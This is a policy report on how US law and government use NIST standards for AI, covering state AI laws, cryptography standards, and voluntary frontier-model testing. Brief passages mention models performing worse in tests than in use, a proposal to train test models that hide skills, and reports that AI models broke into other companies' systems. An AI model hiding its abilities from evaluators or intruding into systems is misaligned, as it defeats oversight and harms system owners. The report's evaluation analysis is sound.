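NIST guidance could gain more force through the rules on reporting serious incidents. New York normally requires a report within 72 hours, but its regulator can instead accept a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer that chose this option would violate state law if it failed to meet the federal standards. California allows a similar substitution for its 15-day rule, as Morrison Foerster (2025) explains.

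A NIST guideline could therefore become binding on a developer that opted into it, but only if the guideline set a reporting deadline or something equally firm. NIST's work on AI incidents had not produced such a guideline by November 2026.

### Proving compliance in a Texas case

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants for Texas employers. The attorney general alleges that a product manager had the software tuned to reject applicants over 50, with the intent to discriminate. The company replies that it followed the AI RMF.

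The attorney general must first give the company 60 days' notice. If the company fixes the software, documents the fix and changes its policies within that time, the state cannot sue. The claim about the AI RMF therefore matters only if the company missed the deadline or could not cure the violation. The penalty is $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable violation and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

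In court, the attorney general would have to prove the violation, including intent. The company would then have to prove each part of its defense. The Act doesn't assign that second burden, but courts usually put it on the party claiming an exception.

| What the company must show | Useful evidence | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The AI RMF is a recognised framework | Its wide use, and citations in other laws | Very little, although the Act names only the companion profile |
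| The company discovered the violation | Dated emails, tickets and test records | Whether it learned of the problem only from the state's notice |
| An internal review led to the discovery | A written review procedure, minutes and testimony from reviewers | Whether the review was real or the company described it that way later |
| The company substantially complied with the newest version | Policies, risk records, test results, decisions and expert testimony | What "substantially" requires |

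For the "govern" function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the company could produce a policy that names the people responsible for the software. For "map", it could show that it had identified older applicants as a group at risk. Test results would be evidence for "measure", and records of what managers did about those results would be evidence for "manage".

Suppose the tests showed that the software recommended 30 percent of younger applicants and 24 percent of older ones. The company had set its limit at a gap of ten percentage points, so it recorded no problem. The state's expert testifies that a careful company would have set the limit at three. The AI RMF has no numerical limit that would settle the dispute. NIST tells organisations to choose suitable metrics and deal with the risks they find, and says the framework's actions are not a checklist. Each side could honestly describe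 its limit as consistent with the framework.

The word "substantially" is also unclear. If the company had relied on the Generative AI Profile and taken 120 of its roughly 200 suggested actions, nobody could say whether that was enough, because the actions aren't equally important and many would not apply to this software.

SP 800-171, the cybersecurity guideline for defence suppliers, is much easier to use in court than the AI RMF. In the MORSECORP case, the Justice Department could compare the score the company had reported with the one the company's consultant calculated. The AI RMF produces no score. Saparning (2026) notes in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that it also sets no thresholds or decision rules, so an organisation can comply fully and still not know whether a system is safe enough to deploy. Saparning is proposing a rival scoring system and has an interest in finding this gap,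 but describes the AI RMF accurately.

Because the NIST frameworks set no threshold for compliance, the attorney general would struggle to refute a compliance claim from a company with good records, and a careful company could not be sure that a court would agree it had done enough.

The state's best chance is probably to compare the company's conduct with the company's own policies. If the company promised monthly tests and ran none for a year, the court doesn't need a number from NIST. The company could strengthen its position with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside auditor, though the certificate would not show that this particular software was fair.

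If a customer's complaint or a routine test revealed the discrimination, the company's lawyers could use one of the other routes, which don't depend on any framework. The intent requirement also limits when the NIST clause helps. Managers who want to discriminate will rarely uncover their own discrimination through an honest internal review, so the defense best fits a larger company whose reviewers discover what one team has done.

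### Objections to citing a voluntary framework

Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's document, so NIST can change the Texas defense by revising the document, without a vote by the state legislature. The 2025 AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. Had Colorado kept its 2024 Act, the federal government would have been editing the standard for a state law against discrimination, although federal law requires NIST to keep fairness and bias in the framework.

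A law that named only the 2023 AI RMF would soon refer to outdated advice. Companies in Texas can switch to another recognised framework if they dislike a revision. But neither Texas nor Colorado provided a transition period for revisions, which seems like an avoidable mistake.

New York's incident rule is better designed because it lets the state use federal work without accepting every future change to it. The state regulator must formally designate a federal document before developers can rely on it, and must withdraw the designation if the document no longer meets the state's conditions.

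California leaves updates to SB 53 to its own lawmakers. A state agency recommends changes to the law's key definitions each year, and the legislature, which passes hundreds of substantive bills annually, has regular chances to adopt them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) acknowledges that state legislatures are active, but argues against copying SB 53 into federal law partly because the text would be hard to update. The group wants a federal law that lets agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results. That would solve the problem of vague duties more directly than a general reference to standards does.

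A state law that recognises ISO/IEC 42001 gives some legal effect to a private text that people have to buy, and so gives some of the legislature's power to a private body. State constitutions limit how far a legislature can delegate lawmaking, and courts can be especially wary of delegation to private bodies. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation of cotton growers charge other growers for pest control.

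These laws delegate much less. Texas lawmakers themselves decided what is illegal, and the framework only helps a company that wants protection. Colorado's risk program was compulsory, so the objection is stronger there, but a company's program only had to be reasonable in light of one of several frameworks. The attorney general and the courts would still have judged what was reasonable.

A more practical problem in Texas is that nobody is responsible for deciding which frameworks count as "recognized". The Act created an AI council but does not let it issue binding guidance. In Colorado, the attorney general could have settled this question by rule.

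A company can comply on paper by buying a set of policies and filing them away without changing its practices. Colorado partly addressed this problem by also requiring the company to find and fix the violation. Texas's safeguard is weaker because it requires the company only to find the violation.

Supporters of these clauses can cite Ohio's 2018 data breach law. It gives a company that suffers a breach an affirmative defense to some lawsuits if its written cybersecurity program "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or SP 800-171. When NIST revises a framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version. Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021.

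The design of Ohio's law is encouraging, but there is little evidence of its effects. The law has lasted eight years, and its one-year grace period is a simple way to handle framework revisions. But few, if any, published decisions seem to address whether a company's program was good enough, and it is hard to tell whether the defense has led companies to improve their security. Ohio also had an easier task, because several of the frameworks it lists contain specific controls that an expert can check.

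The best argument for citing NIST is probably that a common reference saves work. A company that operates in 20 states would rather build one risk program than 20, and a small state cannot easily write its own technical guidance. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Danny Tobey of DLA Piper says the California and New York laws could be the "bones of a consensus approach" for the whole country.

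The argument is stronger for those two laws, whose duties are nearly the same, than for the AI RMF. Texas cites a companion document in one part of a defense, and Colorado no longer cites NIST at all. Even when two states cite the same framework, their courts could disagree about what following it requires.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order tells federal agencies to challenge such laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also tells the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to identify and contest them.

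An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The federal government has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or persuade Congress to override it. A voluntary NIST guideline would not be enough to show a conflict, because it creates no legal duty.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws, although a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, proposes overriding many of them.

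Political pressure may have achieved more than litigation. Skadden thinks Colorado replaced its law "likely in response" to the federal measures. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) treats them as one influence among several, including the European Union's decision to delay parts of its AI Act. Goodwin's account is more convincing because Colorado legislators had been trying to revise the law since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The pressure has not worked everywhere, since New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after the executive order.

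Texas might not resist a federal override of its AI law for long. In a signing statement for the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), the governor promised that if federal law barred states from enforcing AI rules, state agencies would do what was necessary to protect federal funding.

The federal government has little reason to attack the NIST clause in Texas's law, because the clause reduces companies' liability. But if a court or Congress blocked the law's prohibitions, companies would no longer need the defense it provides. If the frontier laws in California and New York were overridden, developers would no longer have to explain how they use standards, and they would no longer face those laws' penalties for violating their own published frameworks. They could still publish the frameworks voluntarily.

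If Congress overrode state AI laws, NIST's documents would stay the same but lose most of the legal force that states have given them. Congress could replace the state laws with a federal duty that cites NIST, or leave them unreplaced. Unless the override also covered ordinary negligence law, a person harmed by an AI system could still argue in state court that a careful company would have followed the AI RMF, but would still have difficulty showing what following it means.

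## Cryptography, where NIST sets the standard itself

NIST writes its cryptography standards itself, and federal agencies have to use them. A laboratory can test whether a product follows the standards, so courts and buyers do not have to guess what following them means. Cryptography is therefore the natural precedent for anyone who wants NIST to do more on AI than convene others.

### The power to bind agencies

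Congress gave NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, this job in the Computer Security Act of 1987. Three years earlier, President Reagan had given the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects military communications, a large role in securing civilian government computers. Congress preferred a civilian agency, so it made NIST responsible for security standards for unclassified federal systems and told it to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate.

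The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 replaced much of that law. Under it, NIST develops standards and guidelines for federal systems outside national security, and must consult agencies such as the NSA to avoid conflicting standards. NIST drafts each Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS). The Secretary of Commerce approves it and can make it compulsory for agencies where that would improve the efficiency or security of their systems. The president can overrule the Secretary. Agencies may set stricter rules for themselves, but since 2002 they have been unable to obtain waivers. A private company must follow a FIPS only if a contract or another law requires it.

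The 1995 Act lets NIST set cryptography standards itself where using a consensus standard would be unlawful or impractical. When NIST wants to replace an ageing algorithm, private bodies often have nothing suitable to offer, and they tend to adopt NIST's choice afterwards. NIST also borrows from these bodies, as in FIPS 140-3, which covers products that encrypt data and takes most of its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790.

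NIST's procedure has some of the openness of a consensus body, but nobody outside the government votes on the result. According to the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST follows the federal rulemaking procedure for FIPS, including a public comment period, although the law does not require it to.

### How an open competition works

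NIST developed its best-known method for setting cryptographic standards, the public search, in the late 1990s, when it needed to replace the 1977 Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES keys were only 56 bits long, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found one in under three days. Many cryptographers also distrusted DES because the NSA had influenced its design in secret. NIST therefore ran the search for its replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in public.

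In January 1997 NIST asked what criteria it should use, and in September it issued the formal call for algorithms. Each entry had to encrypt data in blocks of 128 bits, with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and the winner had to be free for anyone to use. NIST would judge security first, then speed and memory use, then qualities such as simplicity.

NIST published the complete submissions and invited anyone, including rival teams, to break them. At the first conference, in August 1998, other cryptographers found weaknesses in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, almost as soon as its team had presented it. A year later NIST narrowed the candidates to five so that researchers could concentrate on the strongest. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST then published a draft standard for public comment, followed by the final standard,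 FIPS 197.

NIST used the same steps to prepare for quantum computers, which could break the public-key systems that now protect most internet traffic. The post-quantum figures up to 2020 come from *Update on the NIST standardization of Additional Signature Schemes* (Regenscheid, 2023).

| Step | AES | Post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Formal call | September 1997 | December 2016 |
| Submissions | 21, of which 15 entered the first round | 82, of which 69 entered the first round |
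| Later rounds | 5 finalists in 1999 | 26 candidates in 2019, then 7 finalists and 8 alternates in 2020 |
| Selection | 1 algorithm, October 2000 | 4 algorithms, July 2022 |
| Draft standard | February 2001 | August 2023, for three of the four |
| Final standard | November 2001 | August 2024, for the same three |
| Time from call to final standard | About 4 years | Nearly 8 years |

The three final standards are FIPS 203, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and FIPS 204 and 205, which cover digital signatures. Physics World's *NIST publishes first set of finalized post-quantum encryption standards* lists the winning designs by their original names, Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+. The fourth winning design, FALCON, still had no final standard in July 2026. NIST later chose a fifth algorithm, HQC, as a backup for key agreement, and SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized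 Post Quantum Algorithm* gives 2027 as the date for its final standard.

The second competition took longer, partly because the mathematics was less familiar, and the extra years gave researchers time to find flaws in two candidates. In early 2022 a researcher showed how to break Rainbow, one of the seven finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer another team broke SIKE, an alternate, in about an hour on a laptop, after it had been open to public attack for more than four years. If NIST had kept to the AES timetable, it might have chosen Rainbow or SIKE as a standard.

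### Testing products against FIPS 140

Programmers can implement a standardized algorithm badly. When agencies use cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information, the cryptographic module (the part of the product that does the encrypting) must therefore have a certificate under FIPS 140.

To get a FIPS 140 certificate, a vendor hires an accredited private laboratory to test its cryptographic module. The laboratory sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with Canada's cybersecurity agency. After the laboratory and vendor answer the government reviewers' questions, NIST issues a certificate that normally lasts five years. Vendors have a strong reason to seek certification because, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, new federal purchases have required a certificate under the current version, FIPS 140-3, since late September 2026.

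The program has had long queues. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* describes a wait of nearly two years before review could begin, and puts the whole process at 18 to 30 months and $200,000 or more. In 2024 NIST tried to shorten the queue with interim certificates. According to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, these lasted only two years because their reviews were less rigorous. Lawlor (2025), who works for a testing company, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that the program had about 15 staff. Its managers aimed to eliminate the queue by mid-2026.

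They came close. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* still had 182 modules, but only 12 of the 174 it identified were waiting for review to start. Eight of those 12 had joined the queue within the previous four weeks. The other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had waited since 2025. Their wait may not have been due to NIST, which does not begin a review until the laboratory has paid a fee.

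A vendor that applies now will therefore probably wait weeks for a reviewer, compared with most of a year not long ago. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon security component shows 329 days of waiting, followed by 48 days of review and corrections. An Intel module also tracked by sec-certs waited 250 days and then needed another 91 days.

The later stages can still be slow. Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that the software company SafeLogic had submitted a module with post-quantum algorithms on 19 May. Six months later, the module's reviewers were still resolving comments. These figures exclude the time a vendor spends preparing the product and having the laboratory test it.

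### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST's worst failure in cryptography involved a random-number generator. Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read messages encrypted with those keys without breaking the cipher.

The Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator (Dual_EC_DRBG) relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Whoever picked the points could have kept a secret number linking them. With that number and about 32 bytes of output, they could work out the generator's internal state and predict everything it would produce next, including future keys.

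The NSA supplied the random-number generator. NIST included it among several approved generators in a 2006 guideline, Special Publication 800-90, which the two agencies had written together without an open competition. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how a back door in the generator could work. The generator was also much slower than the alternatives, but NIST kept it in the guideline.

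Although the guideline was not a FIPS, the FIPS 140 program accepted its generators, so vendors could use Dual_EC_DRBG and still get a certificate. RSA Security made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products, according to Threatpost.

In September 2013, news reports about documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the back door was deliberate. NIST told everyone to stop using the generator and later removed it from the guideline. NIST (2014) admitted in slides for a cryptography conference that there were "many reasons we should have rejected or modified" the generator. The public evidence strongly suggests that the NSA held the secret number, though nobody outside the agency has produced it.

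A consensus process might not have prevented this. NIST and the NSA also worked on a parallel standard, X9.82, in an ANSI-accredited committee for the financial industry, and ISO and IEC had put the generator into an international standard in 2005. Experts on any of these committees could have demanded new points, chosen by a method anyone could check.

In 2014 NIST asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, for a review. Seven experts examined the records, including the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and a senior ANSI official. They wrote separate reports because federal law on advisory committees did not allow a joint one. Rivest thought few users may have been harmed but called the damage to NIST's credibility "considerable".

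The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology drew four main recommendations from these reports:

- NIST should document its work openly and involve more academics and companies.
- It should hold open competitions where appropriate.
- It should hire more cryptographers, so that it can judge difficult technical questions independently.
- It may ask for the NSA's advice, but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted".

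The review did not cover the NSA's own processes, and NIST had examined the episode internally without a formal investigation. NIST (2015) responded to the recommendations the following February, and in March 2016 it published a final description of how it develops cryptographic standards. The post-quantum competition, which began that year, followed much of the committee's advice. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six public conferences on the competition between 2018 and 2025.

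The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA. The safeguard against bad advice is that NIST's staff or outside cryptographers can recognize it, and that someone acts on their warning. In 2007 the warning was public, and NIST did not act on it.

### HAWK and what public scrutiny missed

The open process worked fairly well in a recent case. In 2022 NIST called for more signature algorithms that could resist quantum computers. An international team submitted HAWK, whose main attraction was its compact signatures. NIST kept HAWK when it narrowed the field to 14 candidates, and again in May 2026 when it chose nine for a third round. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) told the project's mailing list that NIST wanted people to attack these designs.

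HAWK's security depended on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in this lattice could roughly halve the key's strength in bits, but they did not find such a symmetry.

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes about 60 hours of work, costing roughly $100,000 and guided by a researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The attack cut the estimated number of operations needed to break HAWK-256, a small version meant as a practice target, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. It ran in a few hours. The full-sized versions remained far too hard to break in practice. HAWK's designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but the scheme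 would then have had little advantage over its rivals.

Anthropic told the HAWK team about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The team withdrew HAWK the next day, about 17 hours after publication, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists HAWK as withdrawn.

No product had to change, because the attack came before NIST had standardised HAWK, but the design had already passed two rounds of expert review over two years. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Surviving years of public review is therefore weaker evidence of security than it sounds, because its strength depends on how many skilled people tried to break the design and for how long.

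Human researchers might well have caught the flaw before the third round ended. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a person reached similar results later the same week. Qtonic Quantum also reports that another researcher had produced a weaker attack with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, described in a draft dated 17 July.

Checking AI-generated attacks is becoming a separate problem. Anyone could verify the HAWK attack by running the code. Anthropic's model also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, but that attack can't be checked the same way because no computer could carry it out in practice. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

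A more serious case followed in December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the NSA had advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its new standards and urged organisations to switch to them faster.

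Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the two companies will not publish their methods. Withholding the methods is reasonable when criminals could use them, but it prevents outside cryptographers from checking the results as they did with HAWK. Public attempts to break a design work best before anyone has deployed it.

### How well the analogy fits AI

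Cryptographers can define security precisely. A signature scheme is secure if an attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages they choose still cannot forge one on a new message with a realistic amount of computing. In the post-quantum competition, NIST also set strength levels by comparison with existing standards, and the lowest level is about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. HAWK's designers could therefore see how much the attack had weakened their scheme.

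AI has no comparable definition of a safe model. Evaluators can precisely define narrower measures, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes. A high score shows that the model has the ability being tested, much as a working attack shows that a cipher is weak. A low score is harder to interpret, because the testers may have used poor prompts or the model may perform worse in tests than in use. Cryptographers can't prove that nobody will ever break AES either, but they can rely on a cipher to behave the same way in a test as in use.

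AI has a version of public attack. Anyone can try to get a released chatbot past its safeguards, and people can study an open-weight model on their own computers. With a closed model, outsiders see only what the developer lets them see, usually only after release. They may also have to keep what they find private. For example, a method for getting a model used by millions of people to help with a biological weapon is more like the December findings than the attack on HAWK.

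The largest difference from AI models is that a cryptographic algorithm stays the same. AES has not changed since 2001, so 25 years of failed attacks are evidence about the cipher in use today. AI developers replace their leading models within months and can change a model's filters or instructions overnight. A competition as long as the post-quantum one, or a FIPS 140 validation that took 30 months, would end long after every model it covered was obsolete.

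NIST's cryptography standards also had guaranteed users, because federal agencies have to follow FIPS. Banks and browser makers had their own reasons to adopt the government's algorithms, since two computers can communicate securely only if they use the same ones. Private companies have no similar reason to adopt a common AI safety test, and federal purchasing alone would give such a test much less influence than it gave AES.

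Finally, NIST could rely on an academic community that had existed since the 1970s, in which people build careers by breaking each other's designs. Most of this work cost NIST nothing. AI evaluation also has plenty of talented researchers who like breaking things, but the field is younger and has fewer settled methods, and many of the people who know the most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. Cryptography's advantage is a matter of degree, since even there, the Cryptography Engineering post says too few people have studied the main public-key problems to be certain that no good attacks remain.

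### What NIST could borrow

NIST could hold a competition for the best test of an AI model, though it has no reason to hold one for the best model. It might ask for tests of hacking ability, and publish both the criteria and the entries. Other teams would then attack the tests. They could train one model to hide its skills and another to memorise likely questions, and NIST would drop any test that mismeasured either model. A good test could remain useful for several generations of models if NIST updated it regularly.

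Cryptographers publish the whole algorithm and keep only the key secret, because outsiders can't easily check a system that depends on a secret design. NIST could likewise publish how a test works and how to score it. The questions would have to stay secret, and NIST could keep changing them.

The validation program could transfer to AI too, once a reliable test exists. Accredited laboratories would run the test, NIST would review their reports, and each certificate would cover one version of a model with a particular set of safeguards. NIST would need enough reviewers from the start, because a queue of even six months would make the results much less useful. The FIPS 140 program took years to get its queue under control. Developers would pay the laboratories, so government review of the reports would matter at least as much as it does in cryptography.

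The lesson of Dual_EC_DRBG applies most directly to tests that use secret intelligence. The NSA knows things about cyberattacks that NIST doesn't, and it already helps test AI models. If the NSA supplies a test, NIST should record where the test came from, have its own experts examine it, and be willing to refuse it. That requires more specialists than CAISI's budget has allowed so far.

Existing law would partly allow the government to make such a test compulsory. The Secretary of Commerce could arguably issue a FIPS requiring agencies to check whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent before they connect it to their systems, because that test concerns the security of federal systems. The argument is weaker for a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because the danger is to the public rather than to the agency's computers. Either FIPS would bind only federal agencies.

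## Voluntary government testing of frontier models

No federal law requires AI developers to submit their models to the government for testing. The largest American developers have let the government test their models since 2024 under voluntary agreements with CAISI. In June 2026 President Trump added a separate scheme, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to need early examination. Standards bodies have no part in either arrangement.

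### CAISI's agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as not legally binding.

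Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's directives, but NIST did not explain in the announcement what changed.

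Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators learn little about whether a model can write malicious code if it refuses to do so. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and CAISI convenes a group of them called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

People outside government know roughly how many evaluations CAISI has done, but probably little about what most of them found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI published some reports on what models could do, but in June 2026 Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a White House directive had curbed them.

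### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework that works roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
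3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which could come well before its public release. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release instead. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

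Whether a model is covered depends on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop the benchmark and set the threshold. They must consult several other officials, including the director of NIST. The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is over the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. NIST is not among those consulted on that decision, and the order does not mention CAISI.

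The order reverses the roles that NIST and the NSA have in cryptography, where NIST writes the standard and the NSA advises. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) also noted the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body like NIST. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks, so it is a reasonable choice for judging hacking ability, but the benchmark covers only that ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would not be covered, and CAISI's agreements would be the main way for the government to see it early.

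The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits agencies' powers under that section, but not their powers under other laws, such as export controls.

The order also does not specify what happens if the review finds a serious problem. It does not let the government extend the 30 days or block a release, so officials would have to persuade the developer to wait or use one of those other powers.

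### The framework nobody outside can read

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline. Officials went over it with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. The AI Now Institute also names Google as a participant. Neither list includes xAI, although both may be incomplete.

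The White House does not plan to publish the framework and will share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios also reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued about a month later (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-September the government released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, thought they revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the text of the framework, the list of trusted partners and the legal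 authority for the scheme.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of them. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and internal government communications. The last exemption looks the weakest, because officials had gone over the framework with companies in August. The refusal came despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

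### The September pact

Public pressure grew over the summer, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

The main steps in the accord are for each company to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to check that they work, and have a committee of its board review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies also said they would work to stop their AI from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

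Under the accord, auditors will assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended, so each developer sets the standard for its own audit. ISO/IEC 42001 or a NIST guideline could provide an external standard, but none of the reported steps requires the companies to use either or to allow any government testing.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he might appoint a board of about ten people to oversee it. The text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". In November the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News.

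### Who was in charge by December 2026

Control of AI testing has moved toward the White House and the intelligence agencies. On 5 October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). A week later Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to co-manage CAISI.

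As of early December, the framework still appeared to be unpublished, and the government had not publicly named any model as covered. CAISI's agreements remained a separate route to testing. The two may overlap in practice, since the agreements allow classified testing and let evaluators from other agencies take part, but no public document explains how they relate.

### Measured against Circular A-119

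The order's scheme fails all five of the tests that OMB uses for a consensus standard, at least as far as outsiders can tell:

| Test | The scheme under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|
| Openness | The government invited some companies to review the framework, and others have not seen it |
| Balance | Reports mention only government agencies and technology companies |
| Due process | The order provides for no public notice or comment |
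| Appeal | The order provides none, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court |
| Consensus | The NSA director decides after consulting other officials |

The benchmark is closest to a government-unique standard. It isn't a regulation, because developers have no legal duty to take part in testing. The government doesn't breach the Circular by using it, because there is no suitable consensus standard to use instead.

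The access period can still affect when a model comes out. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and wants to give it to its first customers that day. If the model is covered and the government takes the full 30 days, the customers wait until 31 March. The developer could avoid some of the delay by handing over a nearly finished version earlier. But the threshold for coverage is secret, so the developer has to ask the government whether the model is covered before it can set a date. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the access period.

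An ordinary voluntary standard has much less effect on a company that disagrees with it, because the company can read the text and ignore it, or join the committee and argue. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model may not be able to find out why, because the order lets agencies share their assessments "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the agencies.

### One agency that sets the test and judges it

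The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the scheme for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. The "trusted partner" label also has no published criteria, so a bank or a utility cannot tell whether it would qualify.

The criticism slightly overstates the NSA's formal role, because the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark. But the NSA probably does most of the technical work, because neither of the other two has its knowledge of offensive hacking. Outsiders can't check a classified benchmark the way they checked the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, whose public design let them spot a likely NSA back door.

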